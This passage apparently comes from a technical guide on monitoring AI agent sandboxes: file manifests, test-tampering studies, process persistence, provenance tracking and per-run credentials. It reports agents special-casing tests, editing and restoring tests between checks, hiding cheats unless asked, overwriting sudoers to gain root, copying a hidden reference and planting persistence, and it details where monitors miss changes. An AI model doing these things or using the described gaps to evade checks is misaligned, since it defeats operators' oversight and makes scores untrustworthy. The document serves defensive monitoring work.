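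Read-only protection is stronger when the operating system enforces it than when the harness does. The system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) protects finished specifications with a hook that blocks writes through editing tools and common shell commands, but a script might write to the file by another route. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system limits because they also cover subprocesses.

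| Mechanism | Who made the change | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Not recorded | Between two checks | Changes undone before the next check |
| Kernel audit or eBPF | Process, parent process and user | Exact time | Paths that no rule covers |
| Snapshot or container layer | Not recorded, unless the harness compares after each tool call | Between two snapshots | For layers, mounted directories; for snapshots, changes undone in between |
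| Read-only or verified files | Recorded only if an audit rule covers failed writes | Time of the failed write, under the same condition | Files that the task has to change |

### A manifest for the constructed example

In the constructed example, the agent edits the source code and the test and leaves a web server running. Suppose the server also writes a log file. A manifest for the sandbox might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

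| Path | Hash before | Hash after | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repo/src/parser.py` | 4a1f | 9c02 | Yes |
| `repo/tests/test_parser.py` | 77be | 1d5a | Yes |
| `repo/server.log` | (no file) | 3e97 | Yes |
| `repo/AGENTS.md` | 05cd | 05cd | No |
| `/etc/sudoers` | b8f4 | b8f4 | No |

Let D be the set of paths whose hashes differ, including new and deleted files, and let W be the set of paths the task may write to. The suspect set is D minus W, the paths that changed without permission. Here, D consists of the source file, the test and the log.

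Many operators would let a coding agent write anywhere in the repository. The set of allowed paths, W, then includes all three changed paths in D, so D minus W is empty and the check passes, even though the agent edited the test it was supposed to satisfy. Comparing hashes detected the edit, but the check excluded it because the test was in W. If W is only `repo/src/`, the check flags the test, which is worth reviewing, and the log, which is a false alarm. Adding log files to W leaves only the test flagged.

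A narrow W doesn't show whether the edit was wrong, so a useful next step is to run the original test against the new code. If it passes, the agent didn't need the edit to succeed. If it fails, someone has to read the change and decide which version of the test is right.

D should include new files. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a known attack on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which the agent's patch adds a configuration file that overwrites the reported result of each test. The attack leaves the hash of every original test file unchanged. In another known attack, an agent replaces a download utility that the grader uses to install its test runner, and the utility then installs a modified runner that always reports success. A manifest limited to the test directory would miss this replacement, so the manifest should also list the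 programs that the grader calls.

### How often to check

A periodic check can miss a change that the agent undoes. Suppose checks run every T minutes and a change lasts d minutes. If the change starts at a random moment relative to the checks, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The check finds the change only if the wait is shorter than d, so the probability of detection is

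P = min(1, d/T).

A monitor that checks files every 10 minutes has a 5 percent chance (0.5/10) of catching a change that lasts 30 seconds. Checking every minute raises the chance to 50 percent. Detection is certain only if the time between checks is no longer than the time the change lasts.

In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled a failing assertion in the test file, ran the tests and restored the file in its next tool call. The final files showed nothing unusual, and only the signed log of tool calls contained the edits.

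The formula assumes that checks happen at random times, so it doesn't apply to a single check at the end of the run, which misses every change the agent has already undone. It also fails if the agent knows the schedule. Checking after every tool call avoids both problems and would have caught all three of those edits, since the file was still altered when the first call returned. A script that changes and restores a file within one call would still get past this check, so it is worth having the kernel record each write to the few most important files.

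### What to protect first

No operator can study every changed file, so the order of priority matters. Two considerations seem most useful: how much damage a change could do, and how rarely an honest task requires one. For a sandbox that runs evaluations, they suggest roughly this order:

| Priority | Files | Why they matter | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission files, such as sudo rules | Administrator rights allow the agent to interfere with recorders in the sandbox | Make them read-only and raise an alert on any attempted write |
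| 2 | Tests and graders, with the programs they call | A change can produce a pass without a solution | Grade with clean copies |
| 3 | Reference answers | Reading them is enough to cheat | Keep them out of the sandbox |
| 4 | Agent configuration | It shapes later sessions and may start programs outside the sandbox | Let only a person change it |
| 5 | Shared caches | Other runs may read what this one writes | Give agents read access only |
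| 6 | Start-up files | The system runs them at the next login or restart | Block writes outside the workspace |
| 7 | Version history | Old or future versions may contain the answer | Remove what the task doesn't need and keep a copy elsewhere |

On a developer's laptop, agent configuration and start-up files should get the highest priority. Start-up files can run at the next login, which a throwaway container may never have. NVIDIA's security team, whose main concern is prompt injection, treats blocking writes to both kinds of file as mandatory. Its examples include shell start-up files, which run automatically, and Git settings that an attacker could edit to redirect data. Agent configuration can contain hooks, which are commands that the agent program runs on certain events, often outside the sandbox. A malicious hook that an agent adds to a repository can affect everyone who clones it.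 NVIDIA recommends that the agent program not give users the option to approve changes to agent configuration.

Agents also change their configuration for harmless reasons. *Kepler* (2026) reports on runs in which agents played puzzle games. In all 26 workspaces, the agents shortened their own instruction file from 14,844 bytes to about 14,092 by deleting articles and other small words. Twice, a rewrite also changed the copy at the top of the repository. No rule prohibited this. An operator would probably still want to know, since the next session starts from the altered instructions, but an alert labelled "tampering" would be misleading.

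File integrity monitoring is weakest for reference answers and version history, because the harm usually comes from an agent reading them. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the cheating it found in training involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. Neither changes a protected file, so checking files against a manifest would not detect them. A kernel record of file reads could reveal searches of version history.

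### How often agents edit tests

Test edits are common in honest work. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23 percent of commits by coding agents add or change test files, compared with 13 percent of other commits. A rule that flags every added or changed test file would therefore raise an alert on nearly a quarter of agents' commits. It isn't clear how many of these edits weaken a test. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents and developers. When modifying tests, agents added assertions more often than developers did, but the data don't show whether they also weakened tests more often, because a removed assertion may have moved to a helper function.

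Experiments can avoid this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems.

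OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider mix of methods. These included special-casing, which means writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected value.

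Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved most of the honest performance, though agents could still write code that special-cased the tests. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting version from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Because tests are sometimes wrong, an operator who locks them should probably also give agents a way to report faulty tasks.

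Those models are from 2025, and Ghosh ran newer ones on the LiveCodeBench half of the same benchmark, with instructions that allowed test edits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None of them passed a conflicting task. Every cheat was a special case written into the solution, and no agent left an edited test behind.

Adding the sentence "This session is recorded." to Sonnet's instructions reduced its cheats from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks. An instruction not to special-case the tests reduced them to 1, so the threat of detection may not explain the drop. Either sentence is easy to add, but Ghosh tested them on only one model and one kind of task.

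*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) reports a different rate. The researchers gave agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace that also contained the scoring script, and the agents tried to change the script in about half of the runs. That figure deserves some caution because the two models were small and open, and the researchers counted any edit to the script as an attempt. They also ran two agent designs equally often and found the same rate with both models, so one design may have edited the script almost every time and the other almost never.

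### Edit detection, held-out tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching this sort of cheating on 154 programming problems. The problems are mostly solvable, but the agent can see and edit both the test cases and the script that runs them. The first method, edit detection, flags any change to these files. The second uses held-out tests, up to ten per problem, that the agent never sees. A solution is suspect if it passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one. The third is a model judge, a language model that reads the problem and the submitted code and classifies the solution. The researchers ran three commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

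Edit detection did badly. It flagged one run in which Gemini had edited the test script and five in which Gemini had deleted it (another passage gives six). None of these changes had turned a failure into a pass. In the run with the edited script, the solution was also correct by the original script. The deletions came after the tests had passed, probably because Gemini's training had taught it to clean up. By the percentages in the paper, agents had hard-coded answers in 13 runs, which edit detection can't catch because hard-coding leaves the test files untouched.

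Held-out tests did somewhat better. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were cheats, three were shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Held-out tests also missed some shortcuts that passed every test.

*SpecBench* (2026) extends the idea to 30 larger tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. It measures how far an agent's pass rate on visible tests exceeds its pass rate on held-out ones. A large gap shows that the visible score is too high, but the agent might have achieved that score without touching a protected file.

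The model judge was the most accurate. On the 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 caught 10 of 12 cheats and wrongly flagged 3 other solutions. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test case. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not review every solution that all the methods had passed, so they may have missed some cheats.

All 55 cheats in Ghosh's first study left the test files unchanged at the end, so comparing the final test files would have caught none of them. A broader set of fixed rules, covering file changes, network attempts and test values copied into the solution, caught 27. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. It did just as well when it read only the agent's final report, because every cheating agent admitted the special case when asked what it had done. When not asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned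 it in none of their 52 cheats.

| Method | Gabor and colleagues | Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Edit detection | Flagged one edit and five or six deletions, none of which affected the result | Would have found 0 of 55 cheats in the final test files |
| Held-out tests | Flagged 14 solutions: 7 cheats, 3 shortcuts and 4 honest failures | Catch every cheat, because the tasks are impossible |
| Fixed rules over several records | Not tested | 27 of 55 cheats; 5 of 202 honest passes flagged |
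| Model judge | 10 of 12 cheats; 3 false alarms | 55 of 55 cheats; 5 of 202 honest passes flagged |

Judges have more trouble with larger projects. Zhong and colleagues found that judges caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks, depending on the judge. In one missed case, the agent justified code that contradicted the task by calling it "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation. Most real work looks more like SWE-bench, so the higher scores on LiveCodeBench's short problems probably overstate how well judges detect cheating in practice.

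Edit detection is still worth keeping despite these results. How much it catches depends on how a model cheats. It could have found roughly four in five cheats by the Claude models of 2025 on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. It also takes few resources to run and leaves a record that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The results suggest using it to choose which runs a judge or a person reads, with the changed lines attached, instead of treating every edit as an offence.

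### Grading outside the agent's reach

If a grader doesn't rely on anything the agent can change, most test edits no longer affect the score. Atinafu and Cohen scored some runs with clean copies of the evaluation script kept outside the workspace. The agents still tried to edit their own copy, but no edit changed the score. Median running time rose by 25 to 31 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a control agent that changed nothing. They attribute the difference to repeated evaluations and extra trusted checks. This setup did not stop agents from reading the test data during training. Preventing that required a separate rule on file access.

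Clean copies of the tests may not be enough if they run alongside the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues point out that Inspect's scorers run on the host, but when they need to execute the agent's work, they typically do so in the agent's own sandbox, where files and processes it left behind can affect the result. Their alternative, SplitBench, copies the agent's work into a fresh environment and runs it on the test inputs. It sends the outputs to a trusted program elsewhere, which holds the expected answers and decides the score. Code that takes over the test environment can still send back any output, but it can't look up the expected answers there.

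SplitBench converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and its grading agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of attempts. Of 429 attacks collected on these tasks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. This comparison favors SplitBench, because a converted task had to reject its attacks before it counted as finished. When agents could read the grading code and attack freely, SplitBench rejected 75 percent of their attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which separating the grader can't fix.

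### Two cases from OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident also describes two cases of tampering during training. In the first, the task was to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with an "updated" time of noon on April 22, 2025. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser was running with root privileges, and used the browser to overwrite `/etc/sudoers.d`, where Linux keeps rules on who may act as administrator. This gave the agent root access, and it then altered a running process to change the post's time.

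A manifest that covered `/etc` would have caught the overwrite, because no such task needs to write there, so the path would be in D minus W under any sensible W. A list of the container's writable layer would also have shown it, provided somebody checked before the harness deleted the container. Neither would have shown how the overwrite happened. To find that out, the operator would have needed an audit rule on the permission files, which could have recorded that the browser made the write and exactly when. The operator would have had to send the rule's output out of the sandbox immediately, because the agent had root access from then on. File monitoring might have missed the final step if it changed only the memory of the running process.

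In the second case, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored. This gave it access to the original's code, which it copied exactly into its submission.

Here the tampering happened outside the agent's workspace, so a manifest of that workspace would have shown only a new source file, which the task asked for. The reference environment needed its own monitoring. The agent had no permission to write there, so W was empty apart from any scratch space the comparison service used, and any other new file was suspect. A snapshot comparison would have found the files. An audit rule would have recorded the time of each write, but it would probably have listed the comparison service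 as the responsible process, so the operator would have had to match the writes to the service's request log to find the agent. A read-only filesystem might have blocked the writes. The theft itself was a read, which only a record of file access could show directly, though comparing the submission with the reference would have revealed the exact copy.

OpenAI discovered cases like these by searching the models' reasoning in past training runs. By then, training had already rewarded both agents for what they did, which makes similar behaviour more likely in later runs. Checking the files after each run, before giving the reward, could have prevented the reward in either case.

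## Background processes and persistence

Comparing files after a run does not show which programs are still running. In the constructed example, a manifest would list the web server's log file but not the server. An operator can find the server in a list of processes, but finding which tool call started it is harder. The most obvious link between a process and its origin is its parent process ID, which Linux replaces when the parent exits.

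### Parents, children and orphans

Linux gives every process an ID and records the ID of its parent, the process that created it. To run a command, a shell copies itself, and the copy then loads the new program while keeping its own process ID. The Linux man page *credentials(7)* lists two other identifiers, the process group ID and the session ID, which a child inherits from its parent. A process group contains the processes of one command line, so that a user can stop them together, and a session contains all the groups that share a terminal. A program can leave both by starting its own session, as background services routinely do.

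A process can keep running after its parent exits. The kernel assigns the orphan to its nearest living ancestor registered as a "subreaper", and the orphan's parent ID becomes the subreaper's, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024). Without a subreaper, the orphan goes to init, the first process on the system. In a container, it goes to the container's own first process, according to a draft manual page that Biederman (2013) quotes in *For review*. In all these cases, the process list no longer shows the original parent's ID for the orphan.

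In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes finding four test processes in 2026 that had run for 19 to more than 25 hours. Each used about a full processor core, but no terminal in the editor showed them. Their parent was init, but their command lines matched commands from an earlier session, which tied them to the agent. A reply, apparently from the company, called this a known bug and suggested a setting that avoids the orphaned processes but also turns off the sandbox.

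### Keeping the link to the tool call

A control group is a set of processes that the Linux kernel counts and limits together. Container software normally gives each container its own group. In *Control Group v2*, Heo (2015) explains that a new process starts in its parent's group. The parent's exit doesn't move it, so the group's member list still includes orphans. The kernel also keeps a "populated" field for each group, which changes from 1 to 0 when the last process in the group and its subgroups exits. If the field is still 1 after the last tool call, a process is still running. In a container whose first process only waits, the field is always 1, so this check needs a separate subgroup for the agent's commands.

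A subgroup for each tool call would be better still, because an orphan's group would then identify the call that started it. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such subgroups for controlling memory use. *TideSand* (2026) reimplemented AgentCgroup's controller for a comparison, but could not create the subgroups for commands that enter a running container. It had to use one group for the whole sandbox, which identifies the run but not the call.

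The other remedy is to record each process's parent when the process starts. Tetragon, an open-source eBPF recorder, does this by default. Tetragon's *Process lifecycle* describes a start event with the program, its arguments, the user, the parent and the start time, and a matching exit event. A later change of parent doesn't alter the log, so an investigator can rebuild the original tree from it. But the recorder has to be running when the process starts, and if one event is missing, the investigator can't connect that process's descendants to the rest of the tree. Group membership is a useful check because an operator can read it at any time while the process exists. But code with administrator rights on the host can move processes between groups, so an agent that has escaped its sandbox could defeat this check.

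Neither remedy connects a scheduled job to the agent that created it, because the job gets both its parent and its group from the system's scheduler.

### Four kinds of leftover

| Kind | Example | Evidence for it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child still working | A long build | Its output still grows, and a later step needs the result | Wait, up to a time limit |
| Service left running on purpose | A web server that the user asked for | An instruction or a declaration names it | Keep it, with an owner and an end date |
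| Abandoned process | A hung test that the agent has since restarted | Nothing uses its output | Stop it and repair the clean-up |
| Persistence | A scheduled job, a new service, a changed start-up file or an application plugin | An entry that will start a program later | Preserve the entry, find out who made it, then remove it |

Processor use is poor evidence here, since the four orphaned tests in Cursor were busy all day and useful to nobody.

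Some products keep work running by design. Sessions that a user starts in Claude Code's *agent view* continue after the user closes that view. Cloudflare's *Run background processes* tells developers to start web servers and databases with a special function instead of the one for ordinary commands. A monitor can then treat processes started with that function as declared services and look for an explanation when a process outlives an ordinary command.

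Abandoned processes can look much the same. In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, killing an agent's terminal left its web server running and holding its network port, much as in the constructed example.

Unlike a background process, persistence may leave no running process to find. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can set up persistence. It revokes the agent's access, then restarts the container, and checks after each step whether the planted program still reports back. A process merely left running would not survive the restart. Operators can run a similar test by restarting an isolated copy of the sandbox without the agent and watching what starts.

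There is some evidence that agents set up persistence without being told to. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment on a closed network in which agents had to spread copies of themselves. One agent registered its copy with the machine's service manager, and another created a scheduled task that restarted its copy. Neither step was in the prompts. But these agents had the general goal of keeping copies running, so the two runs are weak evidence of how an agent that is fixing a test would behave.

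Bao and colleagues note that whether a new scheduled job is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. For example, a user who asks for a nightly backup expects the system to have a new scheduled job.

Agent programs also have their own start-up mechanisms. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare coding agents with operating systems and treat project memory files and schedules as counterparts of autostart entries. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) distinguishes "hard persistence", in an application's code, its configuration or the host, from "soft persistence", in an agent's memory or skills (reusable sets of instructions). Soft persistence may fail because a later session can read the planted text without acting on it. A plugin is a form of hard persistence because the application that loads it runs its code. In 2026, agents installed plugins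 on OpenAI's package server.

### The before-and-after list

An operator can find leftovers of all four kinds with the same procedure:

1. Before the run, list the processes, the listening ports (those on which a program accepts connections) and everything that can start a program later, which means scheduled jobs, registered services, start-up files and plugins.
2. During the run, record every process's start and exit.
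3. After the last tool call, wait a short fixed time and make the same lists again.
4. Explain each difference from the transcript, the start events or a declaration. Investigate whatever remains.

The records also allow a check on the recorder. Let B be the set of processes in the list before the run, S those that started, E those that exited and A those in the list afterwards. If the records are complete, then

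A = (B ∪ S) \ E,

which means that the final list contains everything that was there or started, minus everything that exited. Each process needs its start time as well as its ID. An extra process in A means that the recorder missed a start. If one is missing from A, the recorder missed an exit or something hid the process from the list. The leftovers are A \ B, the processes in the final list that were not in the initial one.

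For a container, the list of running processes should come from the host, because an agent could have replaced the program that lists them inside the container. For a virtual machine, the list has to come from inside the machine or from a snapshot of its memory.

The harness's own task list doesn't reliably show which processes are running. In experiments with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the command. Stopping the task can therefore leave the command running even though the harness reports success. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports the opposite error, in which finished commands stayed marked as running and cancelling them did nothing.

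### The procedure on the constructed example

Suppose the agent's container starts with a single process, which only keeps the container alive, and the agent starts its web server in tool call 17. The table leaves out commands that started and finished normally.

| Time | Record | Process | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | List before the run | 1, waiting process | None |
| 10:14:02 | Start event | 212, shell for call 17 | Container software |
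| 10:14:02 | Start event | 213, web server | 212 |
| 10:14:03 | Exit event | 212, shell | |
| 10:41:30 | List after the last call | 1, waiting process | None |
| 10:41:30 | List after the last call | 213, web server | 1 |

Here B is {1}, S is {212, 213}, E is {212} and A is {1, 213}. The equation holds, and only process 213 is left over. Its parent in the final list is process 1, which shows only that the original parent has exited. The start event lists the original parent as 212, which the harness logged as the process for call 17. At that call in the transcript, the agent says it wants to try out the repaired code.

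The port list has one new entry, port 8000, which belongs to a server running as process 213. The lists of scheduled jobs, services, start-up files and plugins have not changed, so there is no sign of persistence and a restart would end the server. If the server's log has no requests after 10:15 and nobody asked to see the result, the server is an abandoned process.

If the server is running on a developer's laptop, the operator should also check who can connect. Python's built-in web server, for example, accepts connections on every network interface by default and serves the files in its current directory, which could include the registry token. If a server has started helpers, killing its whole control group is safer than killing only the server process. Heo says that the kernel's command for this also handles processes that are creating children at that moment.

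### Agent-Warden: following influence through files

A before-and-after list can show that a scheduled job is new, but not what later programs did with a file the agent left behind. Agent-Warden, a research prototype from September 2026, tracks how later programs use such files by monitoring them in the kernel. It records only processes and ordinary files, and does not try to work out why the agent did something. Its purpose is narrower than that of AgentLoupe, a tool by Bao and colleagues that also reads the agent's traffic with the model.

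It starts by marking the agent's process and then spreads the mark by four rules:

- **Start:** a child of a marked process gets the mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a new program.
- **Write:** a file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
- **Read:** a process gets the mark when it reads from a marked file.
- **Exit:** when a marked child exits, its parent gets the mark.

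*Agent-Warden* expresses the rules as an equation over all processes and files. Let τ be a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each marked item, and let C be a matrix that represents one event and contains a single 1. Then

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)),

where ∨ means "or" and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition. For an event that passes influence from item u to item v, this means that v is marked afterwards if u or v was marked before. No event removes a mark.

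Small eBPF programs in the kernel apply the rules after each operation succeeds, so a refused write marks nothing. They send each link to an ordinary program, which builds a provenance graph showing which processes and files affected which. Agent-Warden can store the marks in two ways. One version keeps them in a table indexed by process ID, which also works on older kernels but requires the tool to delete old entries itself. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's record of the process or file, and the kernel deletes both together. A file keeps its mark after it is renamed, because the mark is attached to the file rather than its name.

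The exit rule exists for helpers that may live for only milliseconds, such as the `cat` command that a script starts to read a file. The paper's test includes one:

| Step | Event | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts `agent_task.sh` | The script |
| 2 | The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | The file |
| 3 | The script starts `mv`, which renames the file to `target_cpuinfo` | `mv` |
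| 4 | An independent script, `file_monitor.sh`, starts `cat`, which reads the renamed file | `cat` |
| 5 | `cat` exits | `file_monitor.sh` |

Without the exit rule, the graph would connect `cat` to the agent but not the script that used it. The researchers also traced the test with Langfuse, which records events that an application reports about itself. The chain was incomplete because the Langfuse trace did not include the independent script or that script's later write to a log. They acknowledge that Langfuse can connect separate programs that pass on a trace identifier, but the scripts in the test did not pass one on.

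They ran the test 30 times with each version on each of two machines, one with an AMD processor and one with an ARM processor, and inspected the graphs by hand. All 120 graphs contained every expected link. By a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs), the true failure rate for this script on these machines could still be as high as 2.5 percent.

A separate test measured how much Agent-Warden slows a machine down. It repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times, and the researchers took 90 measurements. Agent-Warden added 0.2 or 1.1 percent to the total time on the AMD machine, depending on the version, and 3.5 percent on the ARM machine. Given the spread of the measurements, the 0.2 percent could be due to chance, but the 1.1 percent is clearly above zero. The kernel's processor time rose by 0.6 to 3.7 percent.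 A real agent would probably slow down less because it spends much of its time waiting for the model.

These results show that the rules work as designed with little overhead, but they provide almost no evidence about how well detection would work in practice. The researchers wrote the test to produce this chain and knew which graph to look for. Agent-Warden doesn't raise alerts, nobody tried to evade it, and the paper has no sample of ordinary work in which to count false links.

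False links would probably be common under these rules. If an agent adds a job to the system's schedule, the scheduler reads the marked file and gets the mark, and every job it starts afterwards inherits that mark, including jobs that predate the agent. A backup program that reads one marked file would then mark every file it writes. The paper acknowledges that the exit rule can overstate links, but the test included neither a scheduler nor a backup program.

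Agent-Warden also misses influence that passes through pipes, network connections or shared memory. If a child's original parent has already exited, the exit rule may mark a subreaper instead. The most serious limitation for persistence is that the marks exist only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts. The kernel may also drop a file's mark earlier to free memory. A start-up file that takes effect after a restart would therefore no longer be linked to the agent. Storing the marks on disk would fix this, but the researchers leave it to future work.

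### Destroying the sandbox after each run

An operator can remove many of the processes and files an agent leaves behind by destroying the sandbox. When a container's first process ends, the kernel kills every other process in the container, as Gold (2023) notes in a bug report on the Linux manual. Deleting the container then removes its writable layer, including any scheduled jobs, services and start-up files the agent added there. Destroying the sandbox is probably more effective against leftovers than any detection method, because it also removes the ones nobody noticed.

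*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, which examines agents built for hacking tests, says that operators should rebuild containers for each operation but that only a few systems enforce or suggest this. Setup time is one likely reason. In the AgentCgroup study, Zheng and colleagues measured 144 software tasks and found that preparing the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time, even with the container image already downloaded.

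Disposal can also fail unnoticed. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that disk use grew steadily with the number of completed workflows because existing systems did not clean up after them. Cloudflare's containers shut down after ten minutes of inactivity by default, but a developer who turns this off has to destroy them explicitly. Operators should therefore regularly compare existing sandboxes with active runs.

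Destroying a sandbox also destroys evidence, including the contents of memory, the open connections, the files the agent wrote and any logs not copied out of the container. If the before-and-after lists contain an unexplained difference, the operator can freeze the control group, which stops its processes without ending them, then copy the writable layer and, if possible, the memory before killing the group. Doing this for every run would take a lot of storage, but the lists are small enough to keep for all of them.

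Anything the agent changed outside the sandbox remains after the sandbox is deleted. In the constructed example, this is the second registry token. It could also be a file in a directory shared with the host, a plugin on a package server, or a memory file that the harness copies into the next sandbox. An image saved from a used sandbox would also restore whatever the agent left inside it.

Shared services need their own lists of plugins, scheduled tasks and accounts, taken before and after each run. These lists are harder to interpret than a container's because many runs may use a service at the same time. Unless each run has its own credential, a new plugin could have come from any of them. Rebuilding the service after every run is seldom practical, so an unnoticed plugin can affect every sandbox that uses the service.

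## Unusual account, credential and network activity

Package servers, registries and cloud providers identify clients by their credentials, so how much an operator can learn from these services' logs depends on which credentials an agent used and how many other runs shared them.

### Five kinds of identity

An agent may act under several identities at once:

- **Operating-system user:** the account under which a process runs on its own machine, such as root. In a container, it is often the same for everything the agent starts.
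- **Service account:** an account for a program instead of a person. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, each request to the control interface comes from a normal user or a service account, or counts as anonymous.
- **Cloud role:** a set of permissions that another identity can take on temporarily. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that whoever assumes a role receives a session with that role's permissions.
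- **Access token:** a string that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Anyone who holds it can usually use it.
- **Human principal:** the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

It is easy to lose track of which user an agent is acting for. According to *AI Identity* (2026), agents often replay the user's token or use a fixed key with broad permissions, and both practices destroy accountability. If the agent replays the user's token, the service's log can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If it uses a fixed key, the log may not show the user at all.

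A token can instead name both the user and the agent. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token with the user in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. *HDP* (2026) notes that the underlying standard, RFC 8693, allows nested `act` fields, so a token can also show that one agent delegated work to another.

There is no official guidance yet on how long an agent's identity should last. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether it should be fixed or depend on the task. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE offers a summary of the replies and still invites comments. For monitoring sandboxes, an identity that lasts for one run seems clearly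 better.

### Why runs should not share a credential

As with OpenAI's package mirror, a shared credential makes it hard to tell which run acted. If 40 runs use the same service account, revoking its credential stops all 40, which gives the operator a reason to hesitate. Sharing also hides unusual behaviour, because a role that one run has never used doesn't look new if another run used it yesterday.

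A separate credential for each run avoids these problems. The harness can also limit the credential's permissions to what the task needs and set it to expire shortly after the run's time limit, so a stolen copy soon stops working.

A cloud role does not provide this separation by itself. After a user assumes a role, AWS logs the role's later calls with "role identity only (no user)". The operator has to add the run's name when the session begins. Here is a shortened record of that step, with AWS's field names and invented values:

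```
eventTime         2026-10-01T10:00:03Z
eventName         AssumeRole
userIdentity      user/harness
roleArn           role/agent-build
roleSessionName   run-0412
sourceIdentity    run-0412
accessKeyId       ASIA...EXAMPLE   (the new credential)
expiration        2026-10-01T11:00:03Z
```

The record includes the new key's identifier but not its secret part. Later calls with the key carry the same identifier, so an investigator can trace them to run 0412. If the agent uses this role to assume a second one, the source identity carries over, and AWS refuses any request that tries to change it. An administrator can also use a policy to control session names. The harness should assume the role from outside the sandbox, because an agent that could choose the session name might use one that belongs to another run.

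This method shows which run received a credential, but another run may have used it. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and left credential material where others could find it, so the service should also log the source address of each request. If run 0412's key is used from another sandbox's address, the operator has two runs to investigate.

Keeping the credential out of the sandbox makes it harder to pass on. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a platform that adds credentials to requests after they leave the agent's code. An authenticated call to the intended service had to succeed, and services that echo back what they receive had to show no credential. The platform passed all five checks on where it sent credentials and both checks on whether the code could see them, but these were few checks on a single platform. Adding credentials outside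 the sandbox also doesn't limit what an agent does at the intended service. In the constructed example, the agent could still have asked the registry for a second token and received a usable credential in the sandbox.

### Account events to record

| Event | What it may show | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | A way to return after the run's credential expires | The task includes setting up users |
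| Permission change | An identity gaining access beyond the task | The task deploys a new service |
| Token issue or refresh | A credential that lasts longer or permits more than the original | Client software renewing an expiring token |
| First use of a role | Access that the agent found instead of being given | A new kind of task |
| Use from a new place | A credential that has left the sandbox | The operator moved the work to another region |
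| Repeated denials | A search for something that works | A wrong setting |
| Read of a stored secret | Preparation to act under another identity | A program loading its own password at start-up |

Reads of secrets deserve more attention than they usually get, because the activity that follows may look like ordinary use of a valid account. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* describes the escalation in the Hugging Face intrusion as a short series of credential reads, none of which required defeating an authentication control. Delinea sells privileged access controls.

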